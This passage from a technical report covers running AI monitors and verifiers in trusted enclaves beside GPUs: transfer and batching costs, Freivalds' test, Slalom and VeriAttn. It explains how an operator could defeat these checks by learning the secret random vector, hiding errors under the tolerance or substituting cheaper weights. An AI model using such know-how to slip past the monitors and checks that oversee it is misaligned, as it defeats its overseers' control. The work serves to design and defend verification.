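With a confidential GPU, the staging area holds encrypted data, and each transfer has a much larger fixed overhead. Yin and Wang put the set-up time for a copy to the GPU at roughly 330 microseconds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives 3 to 6 microseconds, but that covers only preparing the cipher. Judging by the speeds in the same test, a complete 4 KB transfer took about 32 microseconds, which is close to the 40 that Yin and Wang measured for copying 32 bytes from the GPU.

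The 330-microsecond figure comes from a busy language-model server that allocated new memory for many of its small copies. In the same server, copies into existing memory took 31 microseconds. But allocation can't be the whole explanation, because the server got no faster when Yin and Wang made it reuse its memory. Merging two of the small copies into one saved about 1 of the roughly 31 milliseconds each token took. Stopping the server from preparing the next step while results from the last one were still in transit helped most, reducing the time to about 27 milliseconds per token.

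That kind of overlap normally saves time, but in confidential mode the copies within one GPU session run one at a time. Sixteen parallel streams of small copies finished no sooner than a single stream. Copies in separate sessions did run in parallel, which raised the speed from 11 to 34 GB per second on a B300. A monitor might therefore do better to open its own session at start-up than to queue behind the model server's transfers.

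A worker thread also helps by waiting for the transfer to finish while the server's main thread continues with the next step. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Yin and Wang's version raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. This closes half the gap, whereas their introduction claims 92%, and the result comes from a single set of runs.

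The size of each transfer makes a large difference for a monitor that reads activations. Asad and Grunseid measured the speeds in this table on a B200, and the times are calculated from those speeds. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each is 8 KB.

| Size of one transfer | Speed | Time per transfer | Time per 8 KB activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs | 63 µs (two transfers) |
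| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs | 4.4 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs | 1.7 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs | 1.1 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1,783 µs | 0.9 µs |

Batches of 256 KB, or 32 activations, achieve most of the gain from batching. Beyond about 1 MB, encryption limits transfer speed. It runs on roughly one CPU core per GPU, and extra threads didn't speed it up.

### A cost model

The same arithmetic applies to every kind of crossing:

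time per item = (fixed crossing cost ÷ batch size) + (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth) + checking time

An item may also have to wait for its batch to fill. If items arrive at a steady rate, the first one in the batch waits for (batch size − 1) ÷ arrival rate.

If a server produces 5,000 tokens a second with a 32-layer model, a monitor in an SGX enclave that reads the 8 KB activation from every layer for each token must read 160,000 activations a second. The table shows how much of one processor core the crossings use at 4 microseconds each, as in *The Road to Trust*, and at the longer crossing time from *Fides*.

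| When the host calls the enclave | Crossings per second | Core time at 4 µs | Core time at 10.46 µs | Data per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per token, with all 32 activations | 5,000 | 2% | 5% | 1.3 GB |
| Once per layer per token | 160,000 | 64% | 167% | 1.3 GB |
| Once per 64 activations | 2,500 | 1% | 3% | 1.3 GB |

At the slower figure, making one call per layer per token uses more than a whole core for crossings alone, and batches of 64 reduce that to 3% of a core. A permanent worker would be wasteful in this example because it occupies a whole core, while even the 160,000 separate calls use only 64% of one at 4 microseconds each.

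Batching doesn't reduce the time spent copying the 1.3 GB of data. In the *Fides* tests, adding a 64 KB copy to a call lengthened it by about 11 microseconds, or 6 GB per second. At that speed, copying the activations takes about 21% of a core. At the 32 GB per second that Chen and colleagues measured in their TDX machine, it takes 4%. Either way, once the host sends batches of 64, copying takes more time than crossing the boundary. Part of the slowness in SGX may be avoidable, since Yuhala and colleagues traced a major overhead to the memory-copying routine in Intel's development kit and wrote a faster one.

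The only way to reduce that overhead further is to send less data. A probe that reads one layer instead of 32 needs 41 MB per second. A filter that reads the text needs far less, because 5,000 tokens at about 4 bytes each take up only 20 KB. Some checkers read attention scores, which take up far more space than activations for long prompts because they grow with the square of the prompt's length.

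Checking time depends on the monitor. Probes on all 32 layers, at about 8,000 operations per activation, require 1.3 billion operations a second, a modest load for one core. An 8-billion-weight classifier that processes every token requires about 80 trillion operations a second, so the overhead of crossing the boundary hardly matters. Batching can also reduce the checking work, for example by using one Freivalds check for several matrix products.

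Batching is necessary if the monitor runs in a confidential VM and the activations come from a confidential GPU. Each second of output produces 160,000 activations. Copying them one by one, at 32 microseconds or more each, would take over five seconds, and copies in the same session can't run in parallel. Transfers would take up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time with 64 activations per copy, and 14% with 16 MB copies.

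### Memory, delay and unchecked output

The delay that batching adds depends on which items are batched. Suppose the server is writing answers for 64 conversations at once, at about 78 steps a second (12.8 milliseconds each), and each step adds one token to every conversation. Within a step, all 64 activations from a given layer are ready at the same moment, so a batch of them fills without waiting and takes up 512 KB. Prefill batches also fill without waiting, because the model processes the whole prompt together.

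The monitor might instead need several tokens from the same conversation, for example to judge a complete sentence. If it collects 64 successive tokens, the first waits 0.8 seconds for the last. Their activations from all 32 layers take 16 MB per conversation, or about 1 GB for all 64 conversations. That fits easily in current protected memory, but it would have caused constant paging on early SGX processors.

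Batches fill slowly when the server has little traffic. With four conversations running at the same pace, a batch of 64 activations from one layer takes 16 steps to fill, and the first item waits about 0.2 seconds. A designer can set a time limit after which the host sends whatever has accumulated. The smaller batches use more processor time per item, but a server with little traffic has processor time to spare.

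Large batches delay the verdict even after they are full, because the monitor has more to process before it returns the results. *Confidential LLM Inference* found the same trade-off with whole language models in enclaves, where larger batches produced more tokens per second but each step took longer.

The operator then has to decide what to do with the output while the monitor checks it. If the server holds it back, nothing unchecked gets out, but the recipient waits. A person reading the answer may tolerate the wait. At 200 milliseconds per token, a rough estimate of reading speed, 64 tokens take about 13 seconds to read, so after an initial delay of 0.8 seconds the checked text arrives faster than a person would read it. A program that needs the complete answer also has to wait for the last batch to be checked.

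If the server releases output without waiting for the monitor, the monitor can only cut an answer short after part of it has reached the user. With batches of 64 tokens from one conversation, the user could have the whole batch, and possibly more, before the verdict arrives. Early release may be acceptable if the monitor only keeps a log or looks for patterns of misuse over days. It is much riskier for an agent, because a command to delete files or send a password takes effect as soon as it runs.

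While output waits for a verdict, the server can keep generating from the unchecked tokens and release them to the user only after the verdict. This keeps the GPU busy, and a refusal wastes only the work done since the offending token. KAIROS treats an agent's uncertain actions in a similar way. Both approaches need somewhere to keep the pending output, and neither works when the model needs an action's real result to continue, such as a reply from a website. The agent then has to wait for the verdict, and the designer may prefer to send that action across the boundary immediately, even though it incurs the full overhead of a crossing.

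## How can a small enclave check a GPU's matrix arithmetic?

A checker in an enclave has to decide whether the results a GPU sends it are correct. The GPU is much faster than the enclave but can't be trusted, because the operator controls it. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) measured the speed gap on MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. An Nvidia Titan XP GPU classified 900 images a second, while an SGX enclave running on one processor thread classified 16. If the enclave repeated all of the GPU's work, the server would run at the enclave's speed. Checking a result therefore has to take much less computation than producing it, as it does for matrix multiplication.

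### Freivalds' test

Suppose the GPU receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should be their product. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1977, the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described a faster way to check the answer. The enclave picks a list s of n random numbers and compares Cs with A(Bs). It computes Bs first and then multiplies A by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices together. The test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each time takes n² multiplications, for a total of 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

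*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives a small example that shows why the vector s has to be random. A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). Their product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Suppose a fault swaps the product's two columns, giving the rows (6, 5) and (6, 7). The older Huang–Abraham scheme, which compares row and column sums, misses this fault because the row sums are still 11 and 13 and both column sums are still 12. Freivalds' test with s = (3, 5) catches it. Bs is (−27, 33) and A(Bs) is (45, 51), but the faulty matrix times s is (43, 53).

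A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, C − AB has at least one row (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) with a non-zero entry, say d₁. The wrong answer can pass only if d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ = 0. Whatever the other random numbers are, only one value of s₁ makes this sum zero. If the enclave draws s₁ from |S| equally likely values, the chance of drawing that one is at most 1/|S|.

Freivalds' original version drew only zeros and ones, so a wrong product could pass up to half the time. Repeating the test k times with fresh random numbers reduces that chance to at most 1/2ᵏ, or 1/|S|ᵏ if the numbers are drawn from a larger set S. The original version needs 40 rounds to get below one in a trillion, but two rounds are enough if each random number has about a million possible values.

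The basic test needs no special GPU hardware and no change to how the GPU multiplies. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using the test unmodified to check large matrix products from a GPU's tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI work.

### Exact arithmetic in a finite field

The proof depends on exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally use floating-point numbers and round after most steps. The result depends slightly on the order of the additions, so a GPU and an enclave can get answers that differ in the last few digits even when both work correctly. A checker that uses floating-point numbers has to accept small differences.

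Ji and colleagues calculated how much protection this gives up when s comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The chance that a wrong product passes one round is at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where ε is the tolerance, σ measures the size of the error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance can pass up to 8% of the time, and an error equal to the tolerance up to 68%. Repeating the test helps much less against the smaller error, so an operator could still make small changes to the result.

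Slalom avoids the problem by doing the checked arithmetic in whole numbers. It multiplies every weight and input by 256 and rounds, so 0.3 becomes 77. This is called quantisation. A layer's output then contains the factor of 256 twice, so Slalom divides it by 256 and rounds again before the next layer.

The test works with the remainders of these numbers after division by the prime 2²⁴ − 3. The remainders form a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, multiplication and division (except by zero) are all exact. No value in the network may exceed the prime, because it would wrap around to a different number. Tramèr and Boneh chose a prime just below 2²⁴ because single-precision floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to that size exactly, so the hardware can do whole-number arithmetic with its fast floating-point units.

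Quantisation reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point in the reported tests. The worst affected network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.9% to 76.4% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. An auditor still has to treat the quantised network as the model under audit, because the original network's output would fail the check.

### Slalom step by step

Slalom, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, divides a neural network between an SGX enclave and an untrusted GPU. Most of the computation is in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights or do something equivalent. Non-linear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, come between these layers. Freivalds' test works only on the linear layers, but the non-linear functions take little enough computation that the enclave can run them itself. On one processor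 thread, they took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network that is older and much larger than MobileNet.

When the user only wants a correct answer, Slalom works like this:

1. The enclave passes the input to the GPU. The GPU runs the whole network and returns the output of every linear layer.
2. The enclave tests the first layer's output against the input and the first layer's weights.
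3. If the output passes, the enclave applies the non-linear function to it. The result is the correct input for the second layer.
4. The enclave tests the second layer's output against that input and continues in this way to the last layer. If any test fails, it gives no answer.

The GPU also has to compute the non-linear functions to reach the later layers, but the enclave never uses those results. Each test starts from an input that the enclave computed from verified data, so an error in one layer cannot pass as the correct input to the next.

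Tramèr and Boneh ran two rounds of the test for each layer, with random numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. A single round with a much larger range would give the same protection, but the products would exceed 2⁵³, above which double-precision numbers can't represent every whole number exactly. With two rounds, a wrong layer has about a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing. In a 50-layer network, the operator has about a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting any wrong result accepted.

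Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. Before the request arrives, the enclave generates a random mask r and computes the layer's output for r. It then sends the GPU x + r instead of the input x and subtracts the stored output for r from the result, which leaves the output for x because the layer is linear. Each mask can be used only once, and the enclave and the GPU have to exchange data after every layer instead of once at the end. A checker that only has to prove which model ran doesn't need to hide the input.

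### One layer checked in two ways

Consider a layer that takes a list x of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W to produce a list y of the same length. Computing y takes 4,096², or about 16.8 million, multiplications. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Freivalds' test saves no work on a single product like this, because the enclave would have to multiply W by a random list, which takes as long as computing y. The enclave saves work only if it can use one such multiplication to check many inputs.

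Batching does this with B inputs that arrive together. The enclave draws one random number per input, multiplies each input by its number and adds the results into a single combined input. It combines the GPU's outputs in the same way. Since the layer is linear, running it once on the combined input must give the combined output. Writing |x| and |y| for the lengths of the two lists, the number of multiplications is

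B × (|x| + |y|) + one full evaluation of the layer.

For 64 inputs, that is 64 × 8,192 + 16.8 million, or 17.3 million. Computing all 64 outputs would take 1,074 million, about 62 times as many.

Alternatively, the enclave can do part of the check before any request arrives. It draws a random vector s once, with one number for each output of the layer, and multiplies the weight matrix W by it. It stores the result, Ws, and no longer needs W. When the GPU returns y for an input x, the enclave computes the dot product of y and s and that of x and Ws. If y = xW, the two must be equal. Each check takes 8,192 multiplications, 4,096 for each dot product, even when only one request arrives.

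The table gives the cost of one round of each check, with 4 bytes per number.

| Method | Multiplications per item, 64 items | Stored in the enclave for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the layer in the enclave | 16,777,216 | W, 67 MB |
| Batched check | 270,336 | W, 67 MB |
| Precomputed check | 8,192 | s and Ws, 33 KB |

Both checks save much arithmetic, but only precomputation saves memory. That made precomputation the better choice on the first SGX processors, which had under 100 MB of usable memory. One 67 MB layer would fit, but a network of several such layers would not. VGG16's 138 million weights take up about 550 MB. At 40,000 cycles per page, paging them all in would take about 1.6 seconds on the 3.4 GHz processor that Tramèr and Boneh used. A batch also needs memory for its own data, and VGG16's layer outputs for a single image come to about 54 MB. Tramèr and Boneh therefore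 found batching prohibitive in SGX.

Precomputation reduced VGG16's memory footprint from 550 MB to 36 MB. The enclave can use the same s for every layer, so it mainly stores one Ws per layer, each only as long as that layer's input.

Current enclaves have enough memory for batching. Tramèr and Boneh got good speed-ups from batching when they ran the same code on the same processor outside SGX. Batching 64 items still takes about 33 times as many multiplications per item as precomputation, but batching 2,048 items takes only twice as many.

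Precomputation also requires fixed weights. During training, the weights change after every step, so the enclave would have to recompute Ws each time. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that very large batches would probably be the most efficient approach for training, but they leave the problem open, partly because training is also harder to quantise.

An auditor has to make sure the enclave computes Ws from the right weights. If the operator supplies a cheaper model's weights at start-up, the GPU can run that model and pass every later check. The enclave should therefore hash the weights as it reads them and report the hash to the auditor, who can compare it with the approved model's hash.

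### Results on early hardware

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop Core i7-6700 processor and a Titan XP GPU. The enclave used one thread, and the baseline was the same network running entirely inside the enclave. The results are for hardware with severe memory limits, and newer servers would give different figures.

| Test | Speed-up over computing in the enclave |
|---|---|
| Single matrix products, up to 2,048 × 2,048 | 4–8 times |
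| VGG16, precomputed check | 20.3 times |
| ResNet, several sizes | 6.6–14.4 times |
| MobileNet, two versions | 3.6–6.4 times |

With input masking as well, the gain on VGG16 fell to 10.7 times.

These gains are far smaller than the operation counts suggest. For a 2,048 × 2,048 product, two rounds of the test use about 341 times fewer multiplications than computing the product, but the test was only 4 to 8 times faster.

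Part of the difference comes from the kind of arithmetic. The baseline used single-precision numbers, while the check needed double precision, which halves how many numbers the processor can handle at once. The check also had to reduce its totals to remainders.

Memory access probably accounts for more of it. A matrix multiplication uses each number thousands of times, so the processor can do a lot of arithmetic on numbers held in its fast on-chip memory before fetching more. A check uses each number only once or twice per round, so its speed depends on how quickly data arrives from main memory, and SGX has to decrypt and verify all of that data. Outside SGX, checking a large product was 10 to 100 times faster than computing it on the same processor. Products larger than 2,048 × 2,048 did worse in the enclave because the three matrices together no longer fitted in protected memory, and paging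 slowed both the computation and the check.

In a complete network, the enclave still has to compute the non-linear functions itself, however fast the checks are. If those functions make up 1.5% of the original work, the speed-up can't exceed about 67 times, even if the checks take no time and the GPU is infinitely fast. In Slalom, the GPU's work took at most 10% of the total running time and the enclave's checks were the main bottleneck, so a faster GPU would have made little difference. Processing several images at once on separate enclave threads gave no speed-up on VGG16, presumably because each thread needed its own memory. Outside SGX, however, using four threads widened the gap between the time needed to check a matrix product and the time needed to compute it.

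MobileNet gained least because its designers had already removed most of the arithmetic. Some of its layers apply a 3 × 3 grid of weights to each channel of the image separately, which takes nine multiplications per input number. Two rounds of the precomputed check take four multiplications per input number, so checking such a layer instead of computing it reduces the multiplications by a factor of at most 2.25. The version of MobileNet with the 6.4-fold gain has no non-linear function between this kind of layer and the next, so the enclave can check both with a single test.

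VGG16 gained most, but this was not solely because the full network was far too large for the enclave and the baseline had to page. Outside SGX, where there was no paging, the gain was still 19.5 times, compared with at most 8.9 times for MobileNet. A large enclave on a current processor might therefore keep most of the benefit for networks with heavy layers, although Tramèr and Boneh had no such hardware to test.

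### Why the random numbers must stay secret

The proof of Freivalds' test assumes that the GPU's answer doesn't depend on s. An operator who knows s can make wrong answers pass. In the earlier example, the correct first row was (5, 6) and s was (3, 5). If the operator adds the error (5, −3), the row becomes (10, 3). The enclave computes 3 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 45, which is the expected total, because the error contributes 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0. Any multiple of that error passes too. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, an operator who knows s can set 4,095 of them to anything and adjust the last one so that the total matches.

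With the batched check, the enclave can keep s safe by drawing it only after copying the GPU's outputs into protected memory, as with any data from the host. It then runs the test and throws s away. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires this order in its design for a small protected module next to a GPU's cache. The module fixes the bytes it has received before any random challenge exists, and it later uses only those bytes. The design includes Freivalds' test as an option, but the reference software that Xue and colleagues ran did not cover it.

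If the enclave precomputes Ws, it has to choose s before the first request and keep it secret for as long as it uses Ws. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same s for n checks raises the operator's overall chance of getting a false output accepted by at most a factor of n. Merbaum and colleagues object that s leaks over a bounded number of queries. Each time the enclave rejects a false output, the operator learns that the error multiplied by s is not zero, which rules out some possible values of s.

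Each false output has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing, so the leak is slow, but the operator can keep trying if failures have no consequences. An operator who could submit a million false outputs a second would expect one to pass about every 13 days. The enclave should therefore replace s after a failed check and report the failure. Replacing s requires one multiplication per weight in each round, about as much work as computing the layer for one or two inputs. A single failure doesn't prove fraud, since memory chips sometimes flip a bit by accident. Ji and colleagues developed their version of the test to catch such faults. A sensible policy might let the GPU repeat the computation once and treat a series of failures as an attack.

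The enclave's hardware must keep s secret as well as prevent tampering, even if the checker's program and weights are public. If s is stored, an attacker who can read the enclave's memory but not change it can forge any result. Chen and colleagues likewise note that leaks from an enclave can undermine the integrity of its checks if they expose the secrets used for verification.

Merbaum and colleagues offer a way to check single products without a stored secret. The checker draws a fresh challenge after the answer arrives. Almost all of the challenge's numbers are zero, so the checker needs only the few rows of the matrix that correspond to the non-zero ones. On its own, a challenge with 40 non-zero numbers would fail to detect a change to one output out of 4,096 about 99% of the time. The checker therefore first applies an error-correcting code, which turns the list of outputs into a longer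 list in which even one wrong output alters a large share of the entries. If every error altered at least a tenth of them, a challenge with 264 non-zero numbers would miss all the altered entries less than once in a trillion attempts.

This is fast only if someone applies the code to the weight matrix in advance. The result is public, so anyone can verify it. But it is at least as large as the original matrix, and Merbaum and colleagues name storage as a key bottleneck of their approach. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the checking side took 7.27 milliseconds, including the time to hide the input from the server, compared with 135 milliseconds for the full multiplication.

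Current SGX enclaves can hold these tables, though early ones could not. A designer who expects the enclave to leak could therefore store the tables in memory instead of relying on a secret.

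## Does arithmetic checking still work for large language models?

Slalom has the GPU run a network's linear layers while the enclave checks the results and does everything else. This assumes that the rest takes little computation. Multiplying by a language model's large weight matrices is still linear, so the enclave can check the outputs with Freivalds' test. Attention breaks the assumption because it produces matrices far larger than its inputs and has a computationally heavy non-linear step in the middle.

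### Attention and the square of the prompt

Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads. Within a head, the model compares every token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, which gives a table of scores with one row and one column per token. The softmax function then turns each row into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the results by their sum. The model uses these weights to average the values. Under Slalom's split, the GPU would send the scores to the enclave, which would check them, apply softmax and send the weights back.

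For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, one such table has 36 million entries. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, as in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the tables take up about 74 GB at 2 bytes per entry. Each layer's tables take up 2.3 GB, compared with 49 MB for the activations that pass from one layer to the next. At 15 GB per second, the speed of Chen and colleagues' GPU link, the attention scores would take about 5 seconds to reach the enclave, and the attention weights would take another 5 to return. Copying data between private and shared memory would add to that time. Doubling the prompt length would quadruple the traffic.

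Softmax also takes a lot of computation on a CPU. The non-linear functions in an image network often replace negative numbers with zero, which takes one comparison per number. Softmax uses exponentials, which take many operations each, and this prompt needs about 18 billion exponentials even if the enclave skips the entries for later tokens. When Chen and colleagues timed the older split on prompts of 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, transfers and softmax took up major parts of the total time, and the enclave and the GPU spent long periods waiting for each other. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes frequent switching between enclave and GPU to the non-linear layers. Its design avoids the switching by keeping only the model's first layer in an enclave, but this hides the user's text without checking any of the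 model's computation.

### The cache during decoding

During decoding, each new token adds only one row of scores, so the tables are no longer a problem. The problem is now the key-value cache, because the model reads all of it for every token. On a busy server, the cache can outgrow the GPU's memory, and the overflow has to stay in the enclave's memory.

Suppose a model's cache needs 131 KB per token, and the GPU holds only 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token conversation. Sending the other 8,000 to the GPU means moving about 1 GB for each new token, which takes 70 milliseconds at 15 GB per second. The GPU's faster arithmetic hardly helps, because the model does very little arithmetic on each byte it reads. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of an NVIDIA H20 GPU with a modern server CPU, the GPU does over 100 times as much arithmetic per second but reads memory only about eight times as fast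 (4 TB per second against up to 500 GB). At its top speed, the CPU would take about 2 milliseconds to read that gigabyte where it is already stored.

### How VeriAttn checks attention

VeriAttn (Chen et al., June 2026) has the GPU compute softmax's exponentials as well as the matrix products. The enclave is a TDX confidential VM, and the GPU can be any model, even one without a confidential mode. The GPU computes the scores, the exponentials and the weighted sums of the values, then sends the exponentials and weighted sums to the enclave. The enclave checks both, adds up each row of exponentials and does the final division. The scores stay on the GPU. The exponentials take up as much space as the scores, but they cross between the GPU and the enclave only once.

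Freivalds' test can't check an exponential, because it works only on linear operations. VeriAttn checks exponentials using the fact that multiplying them adds their exponents. Suppose the three scores in a row are 0, 1 and 2. The correct exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The enclave has secret whole-number coefficients, say 3, 1 and 2. It raises each value the GPU returns to the power of its coefficient, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. The logarithm should equal 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If the GPU returns 8 instead of 7.389, the logarithm is 5.159, so the discrepancy, or residual, is 0.159.

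The enclave can calculate the expected total without computing the scores. Each score is a query multiplied by a key, so the weighted sum of a row's scores equals the query multiplied by the weighted sum of the keys. The enclave can reuse those key sums from row to row. For one head and 6,000 tokens, computing the full table takes 36 million exponentials, whereas the check takes 6,000 logarithms and some multiplications.

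A single wrong exponential always leaves a residual, because no coefficient is zero. Several errors can cancel out, but the chance of this is at most 1/N per round if the coefficients range from 1 to N. The proof assumes that the enclave draws the coefficients after the GPU returns its results. The published algorithm draws them in advance, however, so the enclave has to keep them secret, as in Slalom's precomputed check.

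To check the weighted sums of the values, the enclave uses Ji and colleagues' floating-point version of Freivalds' test. Each decoding step produces only one product, so the test would normally save no work. But the cache grows by only one row per token, so the enclave can store the product of the old rows and its secret random vector, then append one number for the new row. With a 10,000-token cache and 128 numbers per head, a round of the check then takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 1.28 million. The enclave has to keep the same secret vector for the whole conversation, because it would have to multiply the entire cache by any new one.

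### Overlapping and sharing the work

During prefill, VeriAttn divides the attention heads into blocks and the rows of each block's table into tiles so that copying, checking and GPU work can overlap. The enclave can check each tile of exponentials as soon as it arrives, but it can't check the weighted sums until it has all the block's exponentials.

During decoding, the enclave keeps the full cache and the GPU keeps as much as its memory allows. VeriAttn sends some of the remaining entries to the GPU and has the enclave compute attention over the others. Because attention is a weighted average, the GPU and the enclave can each sum over their own entries, and the enclave then combines the sums and divides by the total weight. The enclave's share needs no checking because trusted code computed it.

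Chen and colleagues looked for the best division by keeping the whole cache in the enclave and varying the fraction sent to the GPU. Sending 40–60% usually worked best, and was up to about 1.7 times faster than sending everything. In normal use, VeriAttn adjusts the fraction based on whether the enclave or the GPU is waiting.

VeriAttn reduces the computation inside the enclave but leaves a large amount of code to trust. The enclave on the test machine was a confidential VM with 16 virtual processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and it ran a guest operating system and language-model software as well as the checks.

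### Measured speeds

Chen and colleagues compared VeriAttn with the older split and with running the whole model in the enclave. On an H20 GPU with 96 GB of memory, they tested two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 and Phi-4 with 14 billion each. The ranges below cover all four models, with one request at a time.

| Test | Speed-up over the older split | Speed-up over the enclave alone |
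|---|---|---|
| Prefill, whole model, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 times | 3.14–5.19 times |
| Prefill, attention only, 6,000 tokens | 4.19–4.62 times | 3.05–3.49 times |
| Decoding, whole model, 10,000-token output | 3.86–5.42 times | 2.21–3.15 times |
| Decoding, attention only, 10,000-token cache | 2.88–3.12 times | 2.31–2.70 times |

In whole-model decoding, VeriAttn's smallest speedup over the older split is larger than its largest speedup over the enclave alone. The older split therefore took at least 1.2 times as long as the enclave alone for every model. It was also slower for attention on its own, in both prefill and decoding. It was probably faster than the enclave alone only in whole-model prefill, because the GPU is much faster at the large weight matrices.

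The decoding results depend on the researchers' decision to let the GPU store only 2,000 tokens of cache. An 8-billion-weight model leaves about 80 GB free on an H20, enough for some 600,000 tokens, so a single 10,000-token conversation would normally fit easily. The limit simulates either a much smaller GPU or a server handling about 300 such conversations at once, each with room for 2,000 tokens on the GPU. On a lightly loaded server, the cache would stay on the GPU, and there would be much less reason to share the work.

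The decoding figures for attention alone and for the whole model are also hard to reconcile. VeriAttn's gain over the older split is larger for the whole model, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the two methods treat the other layers alike, those layers should dilute the gain from faster attention, as they do in prefill. The three methods rank in the same order in both decoding tests, so the ranking seems safer to rely on than the 5.42 figure.

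### The gap to an unchecked GPU

Chen and colleagues don't report how much slower this kind of checking is than an ordinary GPU with no checks, which an operator would want to know when deciding whether to accept it. Their "pure GPU offloading" baseline is VeriAttn itself with every cache entry sent from the enclave at each step.

The time spent moving data sets a rough lower limit on VeriAttn's prefill time. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 115 trillion operations for a 6,000-token prompt, which would take 0.8 seconds at the H20's quoted speed. VeriAttn's published procedure returns whole rows of exponentials, including unused entries for later tokens. These rows total 74 GB and take about 5 seconds to send over the link. Even if an unchecked GPU reached only half its quoted speed, VeriAttn would take at least three times as long. Leaving out the unused entries would halve the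 traffic.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) does include measurements of an unprotected GPU, although its system hides prompts and doesn't check results. The system masks the GPU's inputs much as Slalom does, but with noise in ordinary floating-point numbers, and computes the attention scores and softmax in a TDX enclave. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model and prompts of about 100 tokens, running everything in the enclave was 14 times slower than the GPU alone, and the split with noise was 8.4 times slower. If VeriAttn's speedup over the enclave applied to that 14-fold gap, it would be roughly three to six times slower than an unchecked GPU. This is only a rough guide because the hardware and prompt lengths differ, and long prompts could well widen the gap.

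A confidential GPU, where one is available, slows inference far less than VeriAttn does. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, an H100 lost 4.4–7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode. VeriAttn makes sense for servers whose GPUs lack that mode, or for an auditor who won't trust the GPU's manufacturer. Nobody has shown that VeriAttn works for the largest models. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) concludes that CPU enclaves run short of memory bandwidth at 70 billion weights, five times the size of the largest model in the VeriAttn tests.

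### What the tolerance lets through

A GPU that works with 16-bit numbers rounds at almost every step, so even honest results leave small residuals. Chen and colleagues ran honest computations in advance and set the tolerance at twice the largest residual they saw. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on hardware benchmarks, uses three times the measured rounding level. Any such rule lets a dishonest operator introduce small errors undetected. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which covers the same kind of check on several chips, reports that detection falls to zero for errors below the threshold.

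Chen and colleagues repeat each check ten times. The formula from Ji and colleagues gives the chance that an error in one row of the weighted sums passes all ten, ignoring the rounding error that honest computation also produces.

| Size of the error | Passes one round | Passes ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the tolerance | 99.7% | 97% |
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
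| Twice the tolerance | 38% | 0.007% |
| Ten times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

In every layer and for every token, an operator can hide an error about as large as the largest rounding error in an honest computation, but not much larger. An error that small can't make the model ignore part of its prompt, because that would require large changes to the attention weights. It also seems too small to hide the use of less precise arithmetic, the most obvious way to save money. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, a product computed with 8-bit numbers failed a check whose tolerance was based on 16-bit rounding.

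Small errors can still change what a model writes. At each step the model gives every candidate for the next token a score, and when the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny error can flip their order. Batan Arachchige and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token and compared 200-token answers with those from an ordinary GPU. With rounding errors averaging about 0.0001, 16 of 100 answers differed somewhere, so about one token in a thousand flipped. The meaning hardly changed, with an average similarity of 99.7%. When they deliberately enlarged the errors, similarity fell to 83% at an average error of 0.01 and to 10% at 0.02.

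Chen and colleagues found no changed tokens, but they generated only 100 per model, or 400 in total. If one token in a thousand changed, a sample of 400 would often contain no changes. Both experiments also used accidental errors, whereas an operator could choose errors that all push towards the same answer. Such errors are most dangerous when the result is close, as when a classifier's score for a text is near its threshold. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a network, and it does consider an operator who adds a small disturbance after every operation.

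The fault tests don't settle the question, because they used much larger changes than an operator trying to stay within the tolerance would make. Chen and colleagues corrupted entries in the GPU's results, and each of the four checks detected all 1,000 of its faulty runs. Each fault added or subtracted 0.01, or 1% for entries larger than 1. Many exponentials in a long row are close to zero, so a change of 0.01 could multiply one of them a hundredfold or make it negative, and the enclave rejects negative values outright.

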